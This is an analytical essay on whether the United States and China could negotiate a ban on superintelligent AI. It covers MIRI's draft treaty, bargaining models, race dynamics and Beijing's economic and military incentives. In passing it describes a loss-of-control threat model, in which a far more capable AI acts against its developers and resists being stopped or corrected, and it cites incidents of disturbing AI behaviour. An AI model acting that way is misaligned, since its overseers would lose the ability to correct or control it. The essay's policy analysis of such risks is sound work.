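# Could the United States and China Negotiate a Global Ban on Superintelligent AI? Leverage, Concessions and Beijing's Incentives

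## What would the ban prohibit, and why does it need both countries?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many leading AI companies say they intend to. An enforced international ban would prohibit developing ASI until agreed conditions were met, while existing AI would stay in use. Some researchers and politicians want the United States and China, where most advanced AI work takes place, to stop together and then bring in the rest of the world. Neither government has proposed this. At their meetings in 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue and a line for communicating about serious AI incidents, which falls far short of a ban. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so official statements containing the term can mislead.

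A modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training runs on AI chips, which do huge numbers of these operations at once. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Analysts often measure computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, also needs chips but doesn't change the weights.

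The case for stopping rests mainly on that process of adjustment. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet read its goals from the weights or set them by hand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a system built this way and far more capable than people could act against the intentions of those responsible for it, and that they would be unable to stop or correct it. They consider human extinction a plausible result. Researchers disagree about how likely it is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from the top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so a majority put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues reply that no government accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe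 in any other field. They add that a halt would also appeal to people who worry more about engineered pathogens, mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing ASI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The statement is one sentence long and does not specify exactly what would become illegal, who would check, or what would happen to a country that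 refused.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fullest answer to those questions in November 2025, a draft agreement with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. MIRI is a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds ASI with present methods.

Any ban would have to prohibit something that nobody can yet test for. Scher and colleagues define ASI as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector could apply that definition to a model before it exists. They say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Their draft therefore limits training compute and treats unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build ASI.

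Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A developer training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report the run beforehand, hand over code and data for review, use only techniques from an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training below 10²² FLOP would have no oversight. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of models that predate the agreement. Anyone can already download many of these models, so a government cannot recall them, but it can stop people from making large improvements to them.

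The upper limit is low enough that all the well-known models below exceed it, according to training compute estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
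| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 500 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 66 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 15 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 |

Epoch AI labels its least certain estimates "speculative", and it gives no figure for several later flagships, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, the table shows that the cut would be deep, since a company could keep selling GPT-5 but could not lawfully train another model on the scale of GPT-4. American developers would also have to reduce their training runs more than most of their Chinese rivals would. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI.

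To enforce the limit, the draft also controls the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor how the chips are used. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s at full speed complete 10²² operations in about a week, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ would take them roughly two years, and longer in practice. Few individuals own that much hardware, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Commercial AI uses far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and a single large Chinese site, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, holds about 81,000.

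A fixed limit would still become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a trend in which the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had earlier taken about 8 × 10²⁵, more than the estimate for GPT-5. Some advances come in a jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips and the means of making them. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling stays legal.

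Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the research restrictions are the part of their draft most open to criticism. The clause on chips would affect ordinary business most, since it would put the design of Nvidia's or Huawei's next AI processor under international control or prohibit it. But without a clause like this, the compute limit would have to fall every year until it covered consumer computers.

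An executive council would govern all this, beginning with the United States and China as its only members. It would decide by consensus, and each of the two would have a veto over the technical body that runs the inspections. Other countries would join the agreement but not necessarily the council. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks against anyone who still tried to build ASI. The draft does not set conditions for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and expert agreement that the methods would work on ASI. They expect this could take decades.

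### Weaker deals

Governments can cooperate on AI in several ways that stop well short of a ban. The lightest is an incident channel, like the one agreed in September 2026, which lets each side tell the other about a serious AI accident or attack without restricting what either builds. Shared testing practice would go a little further. The two governments would test models for dangerous capabilities in similar ways and perhaps compare results, but each could still train and release what it liked. Red lines would forbid particular uses. MIRI's example is a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which would not restrict models capable of such attacks.

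An agreed slowdown is the first of these deals that would restrict AI development itself. Both countries might cap the computing power that companies use to develop new models, or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. Progress would continue more slowly, leaving more time for safety work. A ban would instead set a ceiling on development and keep it in place until the conditions for lifting it were met.

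MIRI treats the lighter arrangements as early steps toward its agreement, and they may be. But two governments could maintain a hotline, share their tests, honour every red line and still race toward ASI. Only a slowdown or a ban would require either government to hold back without knowing whether the other was doing the same.

### Why one country is not enough

The United States has most of the world's AI hardware and China has far less, though estimates of the gap are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Counting by owner instead, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Chinese companies with just over 5% at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up a third of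 China's total. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one.

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its own technical paper. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

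Other accounts put China almost level with the United States. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, from Stanford's index. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as practically matching Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. These findings can be consistent with a lag of months, because two models can score within a few points of each other even when the weaker one only matches its rival's predecessor from half a year earlier. Easy tests also hide differences. When Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, most of them produced one that worked perfectly. For a ban, the lag in months is the more useful measure because it indicates how soon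 one side could reach the point where the other had stopped.

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. China's best models are mostly open-weight, but American companies release such models too, so this lag does not measure the gap between the two countries.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. They say it is unclear how much longer ASI would take. The six-month estimate may be too low, because Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American ones, by training on the output of American models and by adopting proven methods. If the American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would have nothing new to learn from them. *If US AI slows down, what happens to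 Chinese AI?*, in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts China six to seven months behind now and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American laboratories in these ways.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat by itself and keep its lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the democracies slow down by more than their lead. Both arguments concern a slowdown of months and don't help with a halt meant to last for decades, which would outlast a lead of seven or 14 months. China could not stop ASI by pausing alone, since the most capable models are American and their developers would carry on.

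A halt by the United States and China alone would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up with the two countries in a couple of years. They believe Washington and Beijing together could draw or pressure nearly every other state into joining. That would be harder without China, because its chip industry, though still small, could supply countries outside the agreement.

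Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt. Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways. El Financiero reported in October 2026 that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to accept even a slowdown.

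## When would both governments prefer a ban to a race?

A government will accept a ban only if it expects to do better with the ban than without it. For the United States and China, the disagreement outcome, meaning what each expects without a deal, is a continued race. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to that outcome. If the range is empty, negotiation cannot produce a deal that both would willingly sign.

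Fearon (1995) used this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to ask why states fight. He imagines two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The $20 that each would lose by fighting makes these deals possible, and the shared danger of catastrophe could likewise make a deal possible in a race to ASI.

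### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose each government values a continued race at

(1 − d)(pW − (1 − p)L) − dC

Here d is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that hits both countries, such as loss of control, and C is the harm it would do to each. Without a catastrophe, one country wins. Each government puts its own chance of winning at p, gains W if it wins and loses L if its rival wins. A ban is worth 0 to both. Suppose W and L are each 100 and C is 1,000, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing, and both governments give the United States a 70% chance of winning.

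If there were no danger, racing would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40 to the United States and −40 to China, so only China would prefer a ban. China could offer the United States compensation, such as a concession on tariffs or anything else of value. But China would offer at most 40 and the United States would want at least 40, so no deal would leave both better off.

If the danger is 2%, racing is worth 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 1,000 = +19.2 to the United States and −59.2 to China. A deal is now possible if China gives the United States compensation worth between 19.2 and 59.2. Above a danger of about 3.8%, racing has a negative value for the United States too, and both governments prefer a ban even without compensation.

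China might instead put its own chance of winning at 55%, while the United States still puts its own at 70%. These add up to 125%, so at least one estimate is too high, but each government acts on its own. With no danger, racing is worth +40 to the United States and +10 to China. Both would want compensation for stopping, so no transfer between them can satisfy both.

| Danger (d) | Racing, to the US | Racing, to China (30% chance) | Payment from China that gives a deal | Racing, to China (55% chance) | Payment from China that gives a deal |
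|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +40 | −40 | none | +10 | none |
| 1% | +29.6 | −49.6 | 29.6 to 49.6 | −0.1 | none |
| 2% | +19.2 | −59.2 | 19.2 to 59.2 | −10.2 | none |
| 3% | +8.8 | −68.8 | 8.8 to 68.8 | −20.3 | 8.8 to 20.3 |
| 5% | −12 | −88 | not needed | −40.5 | not needed |

China's optimism blocks a deal only while the danger is low. If the two governments agree on the odds, some payment can secure a deal at any danger above zero, but if China is optimistic, no payment can until the danger reaches about 2.4%. Above 3.8%, China's optimism no longer matters because even the United States, the more confident of the two, would rather stop.

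The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Say the United States puts it at 5% and China at 0.5%. Racing is then worth −12 to the United States and about +5 to China, so the United States would have to compensate China for accepting a ban. Which government must offer concessions therefore depends on what each believes about the lead and the danger, and a negotiator who misjudges those beliefs could ask for concessions when he should be offering them.

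A threshold of 3.8% is low compared with many AI researchers' estimates of the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% in their own model, based on surveys of researchers. If both governments shared that figure and the payoffs above, both would do better to stop now. They may not have stopped because they think the danger is far lower. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss ASI as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it.

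Another explanation is that officials may think losing to the rival is almost as bad as a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. The worked example supports their fear. If catastrophe and losing are each assigned a harm of 100, the United States keeps racing until the danger passes about 29%.

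Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and that a moratorium may be closer to serving their interests than critics assume. They cite opinion polls, open letters by researchers, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI summit, and the safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker about the two leaders who would have to agree. Much of the government action they cite dates from the Biden administration, whereas Rendall and colleagues describe a Trump administration determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race. The preprint by Roussel and colleagues has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

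The worked example also treats AI purely as a contest, which makes a ban look easier to reach than it is. Better AI could bring both countries new medicines and higher productivity whoever came first, and a ban would give up many of these gains. Suppose they are worth 50 to each country as long as no catastrophe happens. If both governments agree on the odds and there is no danger, racing is then worth +90 to the United States and +10 to China. The danger must reach 4.8% before any payment can produce a deal, and 8.3% before the United States would stop without payment.

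Leaving out war has the opposite effect. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could make war more likely, because each government would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage and so many advanced chips come from Taiwan. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an AI programme that still looked harmless, but think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Any such risk lowers the value of racing for both governments and widens the bargaining range.

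### Should China welcome a ban because it is behind?

If both governments agree on the odds, China prefers a ban at every level of danger because it expects to lose. A supporter of a pause makes this argument in Scott Alexander's 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, saying the Chinese are "losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours". He admits it is not obvious that China would agree, but he wants the United States to make the offer anyway and to draft a framework that both governments could use after a frightening incident. His opponent never answers the point about China's incentives because he keeps attacking a US-only pause, which the supporter has not proposed.

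The argument works only if China believes that it is losing. Chinese models are about seven months behind by some measures and almost level by others, so a Chinese official could justify a fairly hopeful estimate of China's chances. China is also behind partly because of American export controls, and an official who expected to overcome them would rate its chances higher.

China must also believe that losing the race would be very harmful. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to ASI. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Not everyone accepts that the first country to build ASI would dominate the others. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against ASI, and other analysts think espionage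 would soon erase a lead.

Suppose China accepts that it has only a 30% chance of winning, but values a win at 10 and a loss at −10, rather than 100 and −100. With no danger, racing is worth −4 to China. It would sign a ban that required no concessions, but it would concede at most 4 to get one, and the United States wants 40. No concession would satisfy both sides until the danger reaches about 1.8%. A China that is not racing for ASI may therefore be easy to persuade of a ban in principle but unwilling to give up much to get one.

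The argument also takes for granted that a ban would treat the two countries equally. Roussel and colleagues show how much depends on this. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or to pause. Pausing removes the danger but slows a country down. The model produces four situations, depending on the size of the lead, the prize for winning and the cost of losing control:

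- In "Safe Harmony", both countries fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In "Preemption", both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In "Trust", each would pause if it were confident that the other would pause too.
- In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The laggard has more reason than the frontrunner to subvert a pause, which is the reverse of what Alexander's supporter expects. Suppose that the winner takes everything, that both countries are fairly sure ASI is possible, and that the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning if both pause. Under the preprint's formulas, the frontrunner will pause whatever its rival does once a catastrophe is about as bad as a safe victory is good. The laggard will keep racing against a paused rival until a catastrophe is about 3.7 times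 as bad as a safe victory is good.

The difference arises because the contest continues during a pause in this model, while a ban in the worked example takes the prize away from both countries. If both countries pause in the model, the frontrunner still has a 90% chance of winning. The laggard can raise its chance from 10% to about 33% by racing while the frontrunner pauses.

A real ban might fall somewhere between the two. It would stop both countries from building ASI but could preserve an American lead in existing models and chips. Suppose that this frozen inequality is worth +30 to the United States and −30 to China. If China is optimistic and the danger is 3%, the United States would have to give China something worth between about 10 and 21. Without the frozen inequality, China would have had to compensate the United States. How much of the American lead survives depends on the ban's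 terms. The MIRI draft would give up part of the lead in models but leave most of the world's AI chips in American hands.

Being behind gives China a good reason to want American development stopped but a weaker one to accept the same limit itself, especially if Chinese officials think the gap is closing or fear that a ban would keep them in second place.

### Why rivals miss deals that would help both

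Fearon argues that rational governments can fail to reach a deal inside the bargaining range for two main reasons. They may have private information and an incentive to hide or distort it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

He changes his $100 example to show how private information can do this. If each person is certain of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. Russia and Japan were in a similar position before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia refused to make real concessions because its leaders did not believe Japan would dare to fight.

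Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims and revealing its plans would have weakened them. AI developers face the same difficulty. A laboratory could show it was close behind by disclosing a new training method, but its rivals could then copy the method.

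Fearon adds that two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same odds. When governments disagree, the cause may be the difficulty of the question rather than secrecy. For AI, difficulty seems at least as important as secrecy. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two honest teams of analysts could study the same models and disagree about who would win.

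A government can also hide how frightened it is. Suppose the United States privately puts the danger at 5%. It would accept a ban without payment, but if it convinces China that it sees no danger, it can ask for a payment of 40. China has a similar reason to play down its fears, so neither government can simply believe what the other says about the danger.

In Fearon's example from July 1914, Russia warned the German ambassador that it would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Fearon concludes that a statement is more believable when the speaker has to sacrifice something to make it. A government might show that its fear of AI was real by halting its own largest training runs for a few months, though this would give its rival time to catch up.

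Even when both governments are honest and agree on the odds, they may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose again that the danger is 2% and the US chance of winning is 70%, and that China agrees to pay for the ban in yearly instalments. During the ban, Chinese chipmakers catch up, until each country would have an even chance of winning a renewed race. Racing would then be worth −20 to both, and both would prefer a ban without payment, so China would have no reason to go on paying. If the United States foresees this, it can count only on the early instalments, and it may refuse a deal that would have left both countries better off.

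Fearon explains preventive war in the same way. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it would have to accept once the other had grown stronger. Powell (2006) builds on Fearon's theory and finds that bargaining can break down when power shifts far and fast. An ASI race could produce that kind of shift.

China could avoid the problem by making its concessions at the start. The two governments could also limit how far the balance of power shifts during the ban. Fearon observes that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength if this persuades its rival not to attack. The MIRI draft's restrictions on new AI chips and chip factories might have a similar effect because they would slow the growth of China's chip industry, though China might object to them for that reason.

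A country that expects its lead to grow has a reason to delay a deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and then use its lead to negotiate safety rules. In the worked example, if the US chance of winning rose to 90%, the smallest payment it would accept at a danger of 2% would increase from 19.2 to 58.4. But the United States would have to survive the race until then, and a deal would still have to be possible. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would still care about safety once it was winning.

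Researchers disagree about whether wanting the same ban would be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Abraham, Kavner and Moon start from this model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it is confident the other has stopped. They reason that states put survival first and that a race would threaten it through war and loss of control.

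If the race is a coordination problem, as Katzke and Futerman argue, talking could achieve a great deal. Fearon thinks it is farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate if that were their only problem. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the two governments would also need a way to catch and punish cheating.

### How the race changes the danger

So far the danger has been a fixed number. In practice it would depend on how many precautions developers took, which would depend on how close the race was. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking more risk. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, the chance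 of disaster is 20%.

The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader therefore accepts an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, it accepts 60%. These figures are extreme because the model lets teams drop every precaution, but they show why a close race between hostile countries could be especially dangerous.

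This complicates the earlier result about Chinese optimism. If China really is catching up, it has more reason to keep racing, but the race also becomes more dangerous. In the worked example, p and d would both rise for China, and whether it came to prefer a ban would depend on which rose faster and on whether its leaders noticed the danger.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. The formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five when enmity is at its highest, capabilities vary between 0 and 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The worked example has only two countries and assumes that everyone else stops when they do. If a third country carried on and caught up, a ban would be worth less than 0 to both.

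Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can raise the danger. With two bitter rivals and the same range of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% when both teams know both. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But Fearon's theory implies that the two governments need to share information to agree on the odds and find a deal. Disclosing their progress to each other could help the United States and China agree on a ban, but it could make the race more dangerous if the talks failed.

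## What would the Chinese government gain and lose from a ban?

A ban would help some of Beijing's aims and hurt others, which the worked example simplified to a few numbers. The balance would depend on the ban's terms. China would give up fairly little under a narrow ban that stopped only the largest training runs. It would give up much more under the MIRI draft, because that also restricts research and new AI chips. Beijing has published detailed plans for AI up to 2030 and beyond, but they are based on the technology continuing to improve, so a ban's effect on them has to be inferred.

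### Growth through wide use of AI

Chinese economic policy on AI aims mainly to get people to use it. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for its AI Plus programme in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The targets are for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation.

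The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 builds on AI Plus. It mentions AI 52 times, against six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan's target is for the core digital industries to make up 12.5% of GDP by 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024 (EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). This target is classed as "anticipatory", which is looser than the binding targets for grain and carbon emissions.

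China's AI industry is still small. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, values the core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, or about $175 billion. That is less than 1% of a GDP of more than 140 trillion yuan. Most of the growth Beijing hopes for would have to come from factories, hospitals, farms and offices that use AI.

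A ban that left existing AI in use would allow nearly all of this. China could probably meet its 2027 and 2030 adoption targets without better general-purpose models. The losses would come later. The State Council expects a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035, and in a ban lasting decades, companies would eventually run out of new uses for the old models.

Scott Alexander makes the best-known case that China cares more about applications than about the most advanced models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts models one or two years behind America's while it spends about ten years catching up in chips, and in the meantime it puts AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States can. He adds that the Chinese mostly don't believe in superintelligence.

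If he is right, a ban would deny China something it is not pursuing and stop the United States from getting it. The ban would also shift the competition to applications, where China expects to do best.

Alexander says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, and the official documents support only part of it. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina collection that the government's 2026 work report does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across most tasks. The five-year plan mentions it only as something for researchers to explore, but also promises better AI chips and studies for very large computing clusters. Chorzempa finds the plan strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition.

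Some of the plan's aims would survive the MIRI draft and others would not:

| Aim in the five-year plan | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| AI in industry, health care and government | Legal with existing models and specialised systems |
| Very large computing clusters | Legal only with monitoring, and not for training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| More efficient training methods | Research restricted for general-purpose AI |
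| High-performance AI chips | New designs under international control or prohibited |
| "Pathways towards general AI" | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP prohibited |

China's planners have prioritized AI applications without giving up on other AI development. A limit on training alone would do little harm to that strategy, but a limit on chips could do more, because applications need a growing supply of them.

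### Self-reliance and the fear of a permanent American lead

Self-reliance means being able to do without foreign technology, above all American chips and the tools for making them. In the five-year plan, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies, and it wants national spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year.

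The Chinese government also encourages buyers to choose domestic products. According to Charles Sun in the DigiChina collection, the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids for government contracts. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design.

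A ban that limited only training would leave these policies in place, but the MIRI draft would directly undermine them. If China needs about ten years to catch up in chips, as Alexander reports, restrictions on new chips would take effect before it caught up. American and Taiwanese companies would also have to stop improving their AI chips, but from a much stronger position.

That position would still matter if nobody could train ASI, because running finished models also takes chips. Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, so it could run roughly ten times as many copies of an equally good model. A freeze on chips could therefore give the United States an advantage in the applications China is relying on.

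Beijing is already trying to get more out of the chips it has. Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina collection that the five-year plan would pool computing power nationally and send work to underused data centres. She cites a Chinese state think tank's estimate that cloud use is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Many Chinese organisations instead run their own small data centres, which use scarce chips less efficiently. Better management could recover some of this waste, but to close the computing gap with the United States alone, it would have to make each chip do ten times as much work.

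The fear that a ban would make the American lead permanent is reasonable if the ban freezes chip production, but much less so if China can keep making chips to run existing models. Freezing the lead in models would matter less, because that lead is only a matter of months and factories rarely need the latest model.

The objection also depends on the assumption that China would catch up without a ban. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be about ten, and large legal exports of American chips could reduce it to around two. At a ratio of 31, China's relative position gets worse every year, so it would do better to freeze the balance now than later, whereas at a ratio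 of two it has good reason to wait.

Chinese officials who trust their own chip industry have reason to resist an early freeze, while those who expect American export controls to hold might want one. The same official might accept a limit on training now but refuse any limit on chips until China has caught up with the United States.

### The army, the Party and jobs

China's armed forces have a growing stake in AI. The five-year plan would speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of defences against them. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare. Drones, target recognition and automated logistics don't require ASI, so a ban could allow most of this work to continue.

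The Chinese army's main gain would be protection from an American ASI, which might be able to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. This protection depends entirely on American compliance. If the United States secretly built ASI while China kept its promise, the ban would have caused the defeat it was meant to prevent.

The army would also lose some future technology. The plan calls for transferring advanced civilian research to the armed forces faster, so a limit on civilian AI would also limit military AI. The United States would face the same restriction. Chinese commanders might mind the inspections more, since foreign inspectors could visit any cluster above the MIRI threshold, including one on a military base.

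A ban would make little immediate difference to the Communist Party's control of information and society, because existing models can do much of the work involved. The State Council wants AI to help the police spot threats to public order and to help officials identify online content precisely. The five-year plan promises stricter rules on internet content and more of the "Qinglang" ("clean and bright") campaigns, which target online rumours and other material that regulators dislike.

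In the longer run, a ban might protect the Party's power. A company or foreign government with an ASI could become too powerful for the Party to check, and an ASI that nobody controlled could be worse still, though Chinese leaders may or may not take that last danger seriously. China already registers algorithms and assesses their security, so approving large training runs would extend a familiar system, but giving foreign inspectors a say in those approvals would be new.

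Beijing's usual way of regulating technology could still make an early ban difficult. In the DigiChina collection, law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a new industry grow and intervene quickly once concrete harm appears, sometimes with sharp policy changes that frighten investors. With ASI, the first clear harm could come too late for a ban to work. Zhang's account suggests Beijing might reject a ban for years and then suddenly accept one after a serious accident.

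Employment gives Beijing a different reason for caution. Under the plan, the government aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, and it admits to "considerable pressure" on jobs and incomes. It will set up a survey of AI's effects on jobs and improve its systems for preventing mass unemployment. The State Council also wants to steer innovation towards fields that create many jobs.

A ban on ASI would remove the most extreme threat to employment but do little about the nearer threat from AI agents. The government's AI Plus initiative would put agents into most of the economy by 2030, and the ban would let that continue. The government hopes AI will create new occupations and fill vacancies where workers are scarce. If AI destroys more jobs than it creates, a halt to more capable systems would at least give officials more time to respond.

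### China as a maker of global rules

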